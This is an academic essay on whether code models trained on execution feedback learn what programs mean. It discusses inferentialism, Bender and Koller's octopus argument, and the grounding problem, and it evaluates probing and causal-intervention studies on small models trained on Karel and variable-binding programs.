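All three arithmetics satisfy the nine basic axioms that Hoare lists, such as x + y = y + x, so only the added rule determines which answer is right. A model that had learned only that this loop returns 6 for an input of 3 would be wrong in every case.

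If the meaning of `+` lies in its rules, someone who grasps those rules should be able to work out what changing one of them does, even if slowly. An experienced Python programmer could also stumble over an altered Python, so a fair test would state the new rule clearly, keep the programs short, and compare the model with people. Thimmaiah and colleagues, among others, have tested models under altered rules.

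### Can an interpreter supply the norms?

All of this assumes that some inferences are correct. In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, the philosopher Saul Kripke asked what could make them so. Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit addition, but they equally fit "quaddition", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. When this person works out 68 + 57, their past answers don't determine whether 125 or 5 is right. Their dispositions don't either, since people are also disposed to make mistakes. The solution Kripke finds in Wittgenstein appeals to a community whose members check one another's answers.

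The puzzle extends to code. Suppose a model has been right about the summing program for every n up to 1,000. Its answers also fit a program that gives the same results up to 1,000 but returns 5 for any larger n. We can run the program on 1,001 to check, but the interpreter's output has authority because people accept the interpreter as a faithful implementation of the language. If it returned 5, its developers would look for a bug rather than conclude that `+` had meant something else all along. Hoare's requirement that implementations conform to the axioms likewise allows for an interpreter that implements the language incorrectly.

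Brandom uses "regularism" for the attempt to explain following a rule as merely behaving in a regular way. Sambrotta (2026) explains in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* that this erases the difference between being bound by a rule and happening to conform to it. An interpreter's outputs alone are only regularities. Training on test results goes further by making failed attempts less probable in future. A defender could call this a simple sanction, and MacFarlane notes that Brandom starts his own account of commitment from people's willingness to impose sanctions. Sambrotta, however, holds that treating a performance as wrong requires holding the speaker answerable for it as well as classifying it. A test suite doesn't hold the speaker answerable.

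The interpreter seems better suited to the role that strong inferentialism gives to perception. Running a program can entitle a model to a claim or defeat one, just as looking at a ball can. The norms still come from the people who define the language and decide what a program should do. Leaky test suites support this division, because calling a suite faulty for accepting an incorrect program requires a standard of correctness other than the suite.

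### Do language models take part in giving reasons?

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that Brandom's theory suits language models better than rival theories do. They think we can apply it to models without deciding whether models have intentions, because it explains meaning through public norms instead of speakers' mental states. They reject truth-conditional semantics for models partly because it would imply that the models' language has no meaning, which they find counterintuitive. They also propose a consensus theory of truth for models, based partly on training with human feedback. Consensus is a poor account of truth about code, though, because the swapped program would still return 3 even if every human rater agreed that it returns 6.

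In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton offers a more cautious defence, describing models as norm-sensitive but not norm-responsible. A norm-sensitive system adjusts its output when it violates a norm, while a norm-responsible agent also recognises its claims as its own and holds itself accountable for them. In Leighton's example, a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia. It apologises and corrects itself when told that the capital is Canberra, but it may make the same mistake in the next conversation. With execution feedback, a correction can last beyond one conversation, because training on test results changes the model's weights. That still wouldn't make the model norm-responsible by Leighton's standard, which also requires an agent to treat its earlier claims as binding, and to defend or retract them when they conflict with later ones.

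Sambrotta denies that models have even partial sensitivity to norms of inference. On this view, models respond only to statistical norms about which tokens occur together, and their outputs merely simulate assertion. Part of the argument concerns training, and it applies poorly to execution feedback because a reward for passing tests depends on what a program does when it runs. A program made of very improbable tokens earns the full reward if it passes. But Sambrotta's main objection is that models have no normative status, so they can't undertake commitments or be held to account. Better training signals don't answer this objection, and no test of a model's outputs could, since Sambrotta denies that such behaviour alone can show understanding. The inference criterion is a test of behaviour, so it can establish at most what Leighton calls norm-sensitivity.

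Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, accept the conclusion that Arai and Tsugawa find counterintuitive. They argue that words have meaning only when whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that models lack such intentions. They also deny that inferential roles could give a model's words meaning without them. Suppose a model's use of "and" follows Gentzen's rules perfectly. An AND gate, a circuit whose output is on only when both inputs are on, has the same structure, and it may have nothing to do with propositions. So following the rules doesn't make a model's "and" mean *and* unless the sentences it joins already express something.

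This argument is less damaging for code than for English. When `and` joins two Boolean values in a program, it denotes the same function that the gate computes, whether the values stand for propositions or voltages. The argument applies fully to sentences a model generates *about* a program, such as "the loop ends for every n ≥ 0", because they have to express propositions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language, English*, with the same syntax as English but wildly different meanings. A model trained on English* texts with the same statistical properties as English ones would end up with the same weights, so they conclude that its outputs aren't sensitive to meaning. We can likewise construct a Python*, with the same program texts as Python but different rules for running them. A model trained only on the texts would have the same weights in either case. But a model trained on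 execution feedback would receive different traces and rewards, so its weights would differ. That makes it causally sensitive to what programs do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would still deny that it represents what programs do, because, they argue, not every effect represents its cause.

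## Can a model learn what programs mean from text alone, and what could execution add?

The Python* example depended on the fact that program texts alone don't determine how programs run. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) make a related argument about learning, that a system trained only on the form of a language can't learn its meaning. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. In conversation, that something is what the speaker wants to communicate. For a Java program, it is the function from inputs to outputs, so on code they side with the denotational account.

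### A learner that sees only code

In Bender and Koller's best-known illustration, two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and eventually cuts the line and answers in place of one islander. It can keep up small talk. Then a bear chases the other islander, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for advice. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail here because it has never connected the word "stick" with actual sticks. GPT-2, a language model of the time, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it the same plea.

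That prediction now looks wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that newer models often give plausible answers to such questions, and in their version of the story the islanders may never notice the switch. The remaining dispute is whether the octopus's messages mean anything apart from what the islanders read into them.

Bender and Koller also apply the argument to code. They imagine training a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs or outputs, and then asking it to execute a program. They argue that it couldn't, because source code contains no information about how to execute it. The model might learn that `n = n - 1` often follows `s = s + n`, but nothing in those characters makes `+` mean addition.

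But real code collections contain unit tests, and a line such as `assert total(3) == 6` pairs an input with an output. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could conceivably work out the meaning of Java from such lines, but only if its developers have equipped it to recognise and interpret unit tests. That learner would have some grounding in addition to the form.

This condition may be too strict. Programmers mostly write assertions that pass, so `total(3) == 6` should be more common in code than `total(3) == 5`. A model can predict text better if it learns what causes this difference, even if nobody has told it what a test is. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) start from this observation and ask whether assertions would be enough for a perfect learner to work out what programs mean.

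### What assertions can teach

In their framework, an assertion is a yes-or-no question about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, meaning the surrounding text. In the summing program with `n` starting at 3, `s` and `6` have the same value after the loop, so the answer is yes. After a single pass through the body, `s` is 3, so the answer is no. The learner can query any assertion and always gets a true answer.

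To emulate a language, the learner needs two procedures. The emulator μ takes one expression, asks a finite number of questions, and produces a representation of the expression. The comparer δ takes the representations of two expressions, plus a context, and decides whether the expressions are equal there. It can't ask any questions itself. The learner succeeds if, for every language L in the class under consideration, every context κ, and all expressions e and e′ that are valid in that context,

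$$[\![e\mid\kappa]\!]_L=[\![e'\mid\kappa]\!]_L\iff\delta\big(\mu_L(e),\mu_L(e')\mid\kappa\big)$$

The double brackets stand for the value of an expression in a context. So the representations have to preserve exactly which expressions are equal.

This is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it validly occurs, a property that Merrill and colleagues call strong transparency. Arithmetic without variables has this property. To represent `2+6`, the emulator goes through all strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and checks whether each one equals `2+6`. It stops at `8` and uses that string's position in the list as the representation. For `3+5` it stops at the same position, so the comparer only needs to check whether the two positions match. The search always ends, because in the worst case it reaches the expression itself.

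Even then, the emulator learns only which expressions are equivalent, not that `8` stands for the number eight. It is like Scott and Strachey's confused person, who calculates correctly but mistakes numerals for numbers.

Hardly any real program is strongly transparent, because a single variable is enough to make an expression's value depend on the code before it. For example, `x + 6` has the value 8 after `x = 2` and 9 after `x = 3`.

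### A constant that assertions can't pin down

Merrill and colleagues then construct a class of languages that no learner can emulate from assertions. The languages contain programs like this one, with any whole number in place of the 5:

```
def leq():
    return 5 < M
print(leq())
```

They also contain the same programs with `print(True)` as the last line. Everything works as in Python, except that `M` has a fixed value that differs between languages. The value can be any whole number or infinity, and the learner doesn't know which. Each language is a small version of Python*, with the same program texts and a different rule for one symbol.

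The learner has to determine in which programs `leq()` and `True` have the same value. Suppose it asks about the programs with 5, 80 and 1,000, and the answer is yes each time. It would get those answers if M were infinite or if M were 1,001, but in the second case the two expressions differ in the program with 5,000. The learner can try larger numbers, but it has to stop somewhere to produce its representation, and M could lie just beyond the largest number it tried. A learner that kept counting upwards would eventually get a no and know M exactly if M is finite, but it would go on asking forever if M is infinite.

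This proof requires an infinite class of candidate languages, numbers of any size, and a standard that allows no errors. If the numbers have an upper limit, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about ten questions for a limit of 1,000. If there is only one candidate language and its values are computable, emulation is always possible because the rules can be built into the emulator. The theorem shows that assertions can't always pick out the right semantics from infinitely many candidates. It doesn't show that a model can't represent the semantics of Python, which is a single language. People face much the same limit. No finite number of correct sums excludes every variant of Kripke's quaddition, yet children learn to add.

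Other assumptions favour the learner. It can choose its questions and gets only true answers, whereas a model trained on text learns only from what programmers happened to assert, and programmers disagree. Merrill and colleagues also analyse text by many authors with different beliefs, in which two expressions count as equal if any author would consider them equal. In that case, even unlimited assertions don't determine which expressions share a meaning. Public code has a mild form of this problem. For example, `3 / 2 == 1` is true in Python 2 and false in Python 3, and programmers have published plenty of code in both.

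### What a real run adds

Merrill and colleagues leave open how much other sources of information would help. In their construction, a single run of an interpreter that displayed the value of M would answer the question. Whether a model would benefit from that run depends on what its developers record. The traces used to train Code World Model omit global variables, so they would not include M.

A reward for passing tests is closer to an assertion, because it only shows whether outputs match expected values. But the model wrote the program, so like the emulator, and unlike a reader of GitHub, it has some influence over what the interpreter checks. The result also comes from running the program rather than from a programmer's belief about what would happen, though no finite set of runs can exclude every alternative.

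Bender and Koller's argument applies to the text-only baseline, but it was not aimed at models trained on execution feedback. If the meaning of a Java program is its function from inputs to outputs, each run supplies one input and its output, which is the kind of data their Java learner lacks. Jin and Rinard respond to the argument with an experiment on small models.

### From symbols to vectors

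Someone could accept that execution teaches a model which outputs go with which programs, and still doubt that anything inside the model is *about* programs. Harnad raised this doubt about an earlier generation of AI in 1990 and called it the symbol grounding problem. A person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would find that every definition leads from one set of unfamiliar shapes to another. Someone who knows Chinese can give the shapes a meaning, but the meaning then depends on that reader. Harnad asked how a system's symbols could have meaning without such a reader.

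Language models compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and Coelho Mollo and Millière call the corresponding difficulty the vector grounding problem. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. Four connect a word's representation to sensory and motor representations, other words, a store of facts, or the common ground between people in conversation. Only the fifth, referential grounding, connects a representation to the thing it represents, and they argue that the problem concerns this kind alone. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, maintains that the problem remains unsolved but agrees that it concerns only referential grounding.

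Harnad proposed grounding symbols in sensory representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this connects one representation to another and leaves open how either connects to the world. They imagine a model trained on complete recordings of what people see, hear and do. It would associate the word "football" with images of pitches and the feel of kicking, but it would still learn by predicting recordings, much as a language model learns by predicting text. Execution traces are recordings of program runs, so by this reasoning a model isn't grounded merely because its training data includes them.

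*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the published version of the argument, sets two conditions for referential grounding. A system's internal states must carry information about a thing through suitable causal relations to it, and they must have a history of selection that gave them the function of carrying that information. The second condition comes from a theory of biological function. Hearts make noise as well as pumping blood, but pumping is their function because it explains why hearts still exist. Likewise, some neurons in the visual system have the function of detecting edges, so if one fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene. Without that function, its firing would only be imperfectly correlated with edges, and firing when there is no edge would not be an error.

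Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text provides the causal relation for language models, because people who live in the world wrote it. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think and talk about it because of what others have said. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) likewise argues that models and people differ little here. It says the difficulty lies in the other condition, since it is hard to see how predicting text could give a model functions directed at particular things in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main answer is tuning on human feedback. Raters rank a model's answers partly by whether they are true, and training strengthens the internal states that help produce true answers.

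### Raters and interpreters

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* objects that tuning on human feedback directs a model's representations towards what people *believe*. Suppose a rater thinks that Python's `round(2.5)` returns 3. It returns 2, because Python 3 rounds halves to the nearest even number. The rater prefers the answer 3, so training strengthens whatever in the model produced it. A reward for predicting the output of a real run would favour 2, whatever the rater believes. The objection is much weaker against execution feedback than against human feedback.

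Access to an interpreter isn't enough, however. In the SayCan robot, a language model breaks requests such as "bring me an apple" into simple steps. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot's body adds nothing to the model's grounding, because the robot's successes and failures never change the model's weights. A model that can run code but never learns from the results is in a similar position. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training on physical actions plausibly gives a model's states new functions, and execution training resembles this.

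In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in systems that execute code would belong to the underlying model or perhaps to the whole loop of model and tools. A model together with its interpreter might count as grounded even if the model alone did not.

The training method determines how directly execution selects what a model learns. If the model is rewarded for predicting outputs, success depends only on what the program does. If it is rewarded for passing tests, success also depends on what the test writer wrote, so a wrong expected value reintroduces human error. Models trained on traces learn by predicting the next token, and Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about whether prediction alone can ground anything.

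Coelho Mollo and Millière think training on text alone can be enough in some formally constrained domains. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. Researchers found that its hidden states encode whether each square is empty or holds the current player's or the opponent's piece. When they changed the encoding of a piece from "yours" to "mine", the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training favours states that track the board because doing so takes far less capacity than memorising sequences of moves.

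Code also follows formal rules. Tracking variables would help a text-only model predict the outputs that tutorials print below their examples, so ordinary training might already select for this ability. Execution training would then select for it more directly, but wouldn't be the only way to produce it.

### The history criterion

The two conditions, applied to code, give the history criterion, where running programs are the thing represented and training is the selection process. High rewards don't show that a model meets this criterion, because training on tests strengthens whatever raises the pass rate, which could be a good memory for common solutions. A match between the model's states and a program's states isn't enough either. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) makes this point more generally about resemblances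 between models and the world.

Applying the criterion therefore requires comparing training runs. Researchers could train one copy of a model on programs with their real outputs and another on the same programs with the outputs shuffled. If the encoding of variables improved equally in both copies, training can't have selected for information about how the programs run. If the encoding was already there before execution training and didn't change, it should be attributed to the earlier training on text.

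The criterion concerns a model's past, so it is independent of behaviour. A file of random numbers that happened to match a trained model's weights would produce the same answers but fail the criterion. The criterion is therefore a poor guide to what a model can do, and is useful mainly for deciding whether the model's states are about programs at all. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't take grounding to show understanding, noting that neurons may represent edges without understanding anything about them.

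### Is a program's output just more text?

A sceptic can argue that execution traces are just more text, so training on them is like letting the octopus tap a second cable that carries the interpreter's output.

This isn't quite right when a model is trained with rewards for passing tests, because the result of a run can change the model's weights without the model ever reading it. It is as if the octopus sent out instructions for building a catapult and received a fish whenever the catapult worked. The octopus would never see a coconut, but its instructions would come to depend on how coconuts fly. The sceptic can fairly reply that a fish carries very little information about coconuts, just as a reward carries only one bit per attempt. But the account of referential grounding requires a causal connection and a history of selection, and it sets no minimum for how much information each signal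 must contain.

The objection also has less force for programs than for coconuts. The word "coconut" is nothing like a coconut, but when a program prints 6, the character it produces can go straight into the training data. This doesn't fully close the gap between text and what it refers to, since a trace only describes the machine's state and the character 6 is a numeral, not the number. But if programs are about computation, an interpreter provides actual instances of what they are about.

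Many programs are about other things as well. Consider a line from a bank's software:

```
balance = balance - 50
```

Running the line shows that a balance of 100 becomes 50 and that a balance of 20 becomes −30. It doesn't show that the number stands for somebody's money, or whether this customer may overdraw the account. Those facts depend on the bank and its contracts, so a model has to learn them from text written by people, such as comments and documentation, or from tests in which a programmer has written down the bank's rules. Even if execution grounds a model's representation of what the line computes, its understanding of the line's purpose therefore depends on the same indirect connections as its understanding of uranium.

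### Whether there is a problem to solve

Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, argues that the grounding problem doesn't arise for language models. He extends the octopus story with two more islanders, who are experts at fending off bears with sticks and talk about nothing else. An octopus that listened to them for long enough could give good advice without ever touching a stick. Anyone who still thinks the octopus lacks something is therefore worried about something other than its performance. Gubelmann traces this worry to a theory he finds questionable, that words get their meaning by being mapped onto things.

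He prefers a Brandom-style pragmatic theory, on which meaning comes from a community's norms. These norms leave patterns in text, and a model can infer the norms from those patterns. On this view, a text-only model could in principle learn what `+` means in Python from what programmers write. Execution would provide more, and possibly much better, evidence about the norms, but it wouldn't bridge a gap between words and things.

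Gubelmann disagrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière, arguing that the original problem concerned symbols in a "language of thought", an inner code that some philosophers posit to explain how people can think indefinitely many systematically related thoughts. Language models are statistical networks, and in 2024 he saw no need to posit such symbols to explain them. He acknowledges that future research could change this.

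Coelho Mollo and Millière's account requires less than a language of thought, though. An edge-detecting neuron has a function and can misfire without being a word in any inner language. If changing the encoded value of a variable changes a model's answers as the program's rules predict, that is a reason to posit a representation of the variable, even if the model has nothing like inner symbols. Gubelmann's argument is stronger against the idea that text-only models cannot, in principle, learn what programs mean. If they can, only experiments can show how much execution training adds.

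## What do probes find in small models trained on programs?

It is hard to know which execution results a large code model saw in training. Some researchers have therefore trained small models from scratch on artificial programs, so that they know every token in the training data, and then searched the models' hidden states for representations of program states. Most of these searches use probes, whose results are easy to misread.

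### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a trained model tracks a variable `s`. They run the model on thousands of programs, keeping its weights fixed, and save the hidden state at a chosen token, such as the one that ends a line assigning to `s`. They also run the programs in an interpreter to get the true value of `s` at that point. Each hidden state, paired with the true value, is one training example for the probe, a separate classifier that receives only the hidden state. The researcher then tests the probe on programs it was not trained on.

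The simplest probes are linear. For every possible value v, a linear probe has a list of weights a and a constant b, and it predicts the value that scores highest for the hidden state h:

$$\hat{v}=\arg\max_v\,(a_v\cdot h+b_v)$$

Larger, nonlinear probes are small neural networks with one or more layers between h and the prediction, so they can do more computation themselves.

A probe's accuracy needs a baseline. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks whether a hypothetical accuracy of 87.8% is high or low. One baseline is always guessing the most common value. Webb and Ramapuram (2026), in *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation*, trained a model on short arithmetic programs and then used a linear classifier to try to read the computed numbers from its last layer. The classifier was right about as often as this baseline, so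 its accuracy alone is little evidence of what the model encodes. Another baseline is a network with random weights. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes recovered a lot of information even from such networks.

A more serious problem is that the probe itself trains on the right answers, so a large enough probe could learn to run the program from just a copy of the code. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict the part of speech of English words. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be tagged as a verb in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang define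 a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One-layer nonlinear | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes do equally well on the real tags, but the nonlinear one could memorise nearly any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. When Hewitt and Liang cut the nonlinear probe's middle layer from 1,000 units to 10, its selectivity rose to 16.6 and it lost almost no accuracy on the real tags.

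*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best strategy for a control task is pure memorisation. A real tagger has to work out whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence, while the control task gives the word the same tag everywhere. This objection matters even more for programs, where the worry is that the probe itself executes the code, because testing its capacity to memorise random labels doesn't address that.

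### A robot on a grid

Jin and Rinard designed a control for this concern. Their programs are written in Karel, a teaching language from the 1970s, and use five commands to control a robot on an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles and markers. `move` takes the robot one square forward unless an obstacle is in the way, `turnRight` and `turnLeft` turn it in place, and `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add and remove a marker on its square.

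Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands, with no branches or loops. They ran each program on five random grids and wrote out the input and output grids as text, followed by the program. They then trained a 350-million-parameter model on this text with ordinary next-token prediction. The text included the robot's starting and final states, but none of the states in between.

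After training, the model received new sets of five input and output grids and had to write a program that turned every input into its output. It succeeded in 92.4% of cases. It had reached this level in three phases:

- For the first half of training, it produced repetitive programs and was right about 10% of the time. At one point it answered every request with nine `pickMarker` commands.
- In the third quarter, its programs became much more varied, but its success rate rose only to 25%.
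- In the last quarter, the variety stayed about the same while the success rate climbed above 90%.

Jin and Rinard call these phases babbling, syntax acquisition and semantics acquisition.

They saved the model's hidden states while it was writing programs and averaged them over all layers. They then ran the same programs on the input grids and trained probes to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. They define the current state as the state after the command that the model is about to write, so the probe has to predict the effect of a command that isn't in the text yet. The geometric mean of the three accuracies was 63.2% for the linear probe, 79.1% for the one-layer nonlinear probe and 82.3% for the two-layer probe.

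The training text contained only the results of six or more commands, so the model could not simply have recalled the robot's position after shorter sequences. The two-layer probe still read that position correctly 93.3% of the time after one command and 74.9% after five. One would expect this decline if the model computes each position from the previous one and its errors add up.

Over the second half of training, the probes' scores rose almost in step with the model's success rate. This is limited evidence, because many things about a model improve together during training and the comparison uses only about ten snapshots of one model.

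Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict states further ahead. They compared these probes with a baseline that is given the exact current state and predicts that it won't change.

| | Current state | One command later | Two commands later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2% | 61.1% | 60.1% |
| One-layer nonlinear probe | 79.1% | 75.1% | 72.5% |
| Two-layer nonlinear probe | 82.3% | 79.2% | 77.3% |
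| Baseline | 100% | 83.9% | 75.6% |

The probes beat the baseline in only one case, when the two-layer probe predicts two commands ahead, and the margin is just 1.7 points. Jin and Rinard also point out that the probes' accuracy falls much more slowly than the baseline's. They take both results as signs that the model encodes what it is going to write. That seems plausible, but the prompt contains the output grids, which already reveal a lot about where the robot is heading.

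### Giving the commands other meanings

The hidden states might record only the grids and commands, and the probe itself might learn to execute the commands. Jin and Rinard reasoned that, if so, a probe should learn to execute them under different rules just as well. They kept the hidden states and the programs, reran the programs under new rules to get new program states, and trained new probes to predict those program states from the original hidden states.

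They tried two sets of rules. The "flip" rules exchange left and right turns. The "adversarial" rules change every command:

| Command | Flip meaning | Adversarial meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `move` | `move` | `turnLeft` |
| `turnRight` | `turnLeft` | `move` |
| `turnLeft` | `turnRight` | `turnRight` |
| `putMarker` | `putMarker` | `turnLeft` |
| `pickMarker` | `pickMarker` | `turnRight` |

Suppose the robot faces north on an open grid and the program is `turnRight`, `move`. Under the original rules, it turns east and moves one square. Under the flip rules, it turns west and moves one square. Under the adversarial rules, `turnRight` moves it one square north, and `move` then turns it to face west.

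The flipped result is a mirror image of the original. If the model encodes the robot's true state, a probe can get most flipped states right by swapping east and west, so we should expect only a small drop in accuracy. The adversarial rules are a stricter test because the true state doesn't determine the adversarial one. The program `turnLeft`, `turnLeft`, `turnLeft`, `move` also puts the robot one square east of its start, facing east, but under the adversarial rules the robot ends on its starting square, facing south.

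| Probe | Original rules | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer nonlinear | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer nonlinear | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse under the adversarial rules than under the original ones, which counts against the idea that the hidden states contain *only* a record of the text. But they probably also contain such a record. When the target was the state two commands earlier, the two-layer probe scored 83.1% under the adversarial rules and 85.4% under the original ones, and it could hardly have done that well without a good deal of information about the commands themselves.

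In *Latent Causal Probing* (2024), Jin and Rinard themselves identified two faults in this control. First, the two marker commands don't affect anything the probes predict under the original rules, but they turn the robot under the adversarial rules, so the adversarial task may be harder. Second, the prompt contained output grids produced under the original rules, which gave the original probe an unfair advantage. An extra test in their first paper had blanked out those grids and made the model process the original random programs. The one-layer probe's score then fell to 62.3% under the original rules. Its score was practically the same under the flip rules, but still 12 points lower under the adversarial rules than under the original ones.

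The follow-up also explains that a fair control has to measure how much training on true results helps. Let M be the true rules, M′ the alternative rules, and acc(A, B) the accuracy of a probe for states under rules B when the model's training data followed rules A. The benefit of training on true results is acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M), but measuring it directly requires training a second language model. Training a second probe takes much less compute, but it measures acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′) instead. If M′ only swaps the meanings of two commands, the two languages are identical apart from the command names, so acc(M, M′) should equal acc(M′, M) and the second probe gives the intended measurement.

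In the new experiment, Jin and Rinard used random programs, replaced the output grids with copies of the input, and permuted the meanings of only `move` and the two turns. For states after six to ten commands, the nonlinear probes did about 12 and 15 points better under the true rules than under the permuted ones. For shorter and longer sequences, whose results the training text never showed, the advantage was about 4 and 7 points. Swapping the meanings of only `move` and `turnLeft` gave nearly the same results. When only left and right were swapped, the difference was noise around zero, which Jin and Rinard attribute to the mirror-image effect. So some of the information the probes extract comes from the model, but much less than a score of 79% or 82% suggests.

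### Results of runs in the training text

The training text in Jin and Rinard's experiment included output grids produced by running the programs, although they present the experiment as evidence that a model can learn what programs mean from text and next-token prediction alone. The grids are execution feedback in its simplest form, which Bender and Koller's imagined Java learner lacks. The experiment still counts against Bender and Koller's suggestion that such a learner must already be able to interpret tests, since nobody told this model what the grids were for.

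The programs were also random sequences of commands. Without the grids, the model could have learned almost nothing from the text except the five commands and the usual length of a program. It must therefore have learned whatever it encodes about the effects of `turnRight` from the recorded results. The experiment is therefore better evidence for execution feedback than for learning from bare code, but it doesn't show that execution feedback adds much for a model that has already read human-written code with names, comments and documentation.

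The Karel programs also have no loops, so every command runs exactly once and has a single state for a probe to look for. In the summing program, the line `s = s + n` appears once but runs three times when n starts at 3, with a different result each time, so a probe at that line would have no single right answer. A model that handles loops has to keep track of the passes in some other way, and the Karel experiment can't show whether a model does this.

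### Following a chain of variables

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, combined probes with causal interventions, in which researchers change hidden states during a run and see what the model does. They trained a model with 37.8 million weights on 450,000 programs of 17 lines. The first 16 lines assign a digit or another variable to a variable, and the last line asks for one variable's value. Here is a shorter program of the same kind:

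```
k = 2
m = k
b = 8
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The answer is 8, and finding it takes three steps, from z to q to b to 8. The lines about k and m are distractors. Each training program came with its correct answer, so this model also learned from results.

This model, too, learned in phases. At first it answered with arbitrary digits and was right about 12% of the time. Then its accuracy jumped to 56% because it had picked up a shortcut, answering with the digit on the first line or sometimes the second. Later it learned to follow the chains and got over 99.9% right on new programs.

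Wu and colleagues expected the hidden states at the end of each line to contain the full program state, and trained linear probes there to predict the values of all 26 possible variables. In the best layer, the probes got only 30.87% of the assigned variables' values right, compared with about 10% for random guessing. They got the full state right in 8.90% of cases. Even that figure may overstate how well the model tracks program state, because only one variable has a value after the first line. If all 16 lines count equally, a probe that succeeded on every first line and failed everywhere else would score 6.25%.

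The interventions gave very different results. In the example, an intervention would run the model on the original program and on a version with `b = 8` changed to `b = 5`. It would then rerun the original program, but replace the hidden state at one token and one layer with the one from the changed version. If the model now answers 5, that hidden state was carrying the value that determines the answer.

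Wu and colleagues traced the value's route by repeating this across tokens and layers. The value starts at the digit in `b = 8`. In the middle layers it reaches the `b` in `q = b` and then the `q` in `z = q`. By layer 10 it is at the queried variable in the last line, and it then moves to the final colon, where the model produces its answer. Attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, carry the value along this route. One head takes part in both the second and third steps, so the model seems to reuse some components across steps.

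Wu and colleagues also found ten directions in the hidden state that a linear classifier could use to predict the digit, and 26 that it could use to predict the variable's name. Swapping only the digit directions between two programs changed the answer as predicted in 92.17% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87.08%.

The first-line shortcut never disappeared. When the answer is on the first line and takes more than one step to find, the model usually sends it to the final colon in an early layer, without following the chain. This works on programs of about the usual length, but accuracy on first-line answers drops sharply when programs have fewer than 14 lines or more than 17. When the answer is further down, the model handles programs of 2 to 25 lines, and it can follow chains of up to 13 steps although it never saw more than four in training. Because the model is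 99.9% accurate on programs like those in training, testing it only on such programs would not reveal the difference between the two methods.

### When probes and interventions disagree

The success of Wu and colleagues' interventions doesn't show that their probes were wrong. The failed probes tested for all the variables at once at the end of a line, while the interventions targeted a single value at the token where the program assigns it. Linear classifiers even helped to find the directions used in the successful interventions.

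Wu and colleagues suggest that the model saves computation by tracking only the variables that matter for the answer. This can't be quite right, because the model processes text from left to right. When it reaches `q = b`, it hasn't seen the last line, which names the queried variable, so it has to work out q's value in case it is needed. A more likely explanation is that the model stores each variable's value at the line that assigns it and looks it up later. The program state would then be spread over many tokens rather than contained in a single hidden state.

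The representation criterion should allow for this, since the operational account of meaning does not require the whole state to be in one place. A failed probe is therefore evidence only that the state is not represented in the location and format the researcher tested.

A successful probe establishes only half of the criterion, since the model must also use the information the probe reads. Belinkov describes experiments in which removing a property such as part of speech from a model's hidden states didn't necessarily make its predictions much worse, even when probes had read the property well. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that many of the features probes rely on most have little influence on the model's behavior, although some affect both the probe and the model.

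Both kinds of mismatch can occur in a single network. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied an image model that counts objects. In its last layers, probes could read the total with over 90% accuracy from the hidden states for the parts of the image containing objects, but swapping those states had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes read the total poorly, yet swapping the hidden states could change the answer from 1 to 2.

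If an intervention changes a model's answer, that shows only that the hidden state had some influence, which could be true even of a state that encodes no value. The evidence is much stronger when the answer changes to the *specific* value that follows from the program's rules, as it does when 8 becomes 5. Researchers also have to limit how freely they match parts of a network to steps of a program. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without such limits, and under fairly mild assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm. This objection mostly doesn't apply to Wu and colleagues, because they swapped either whole hidden states or a small number of fixed directions.

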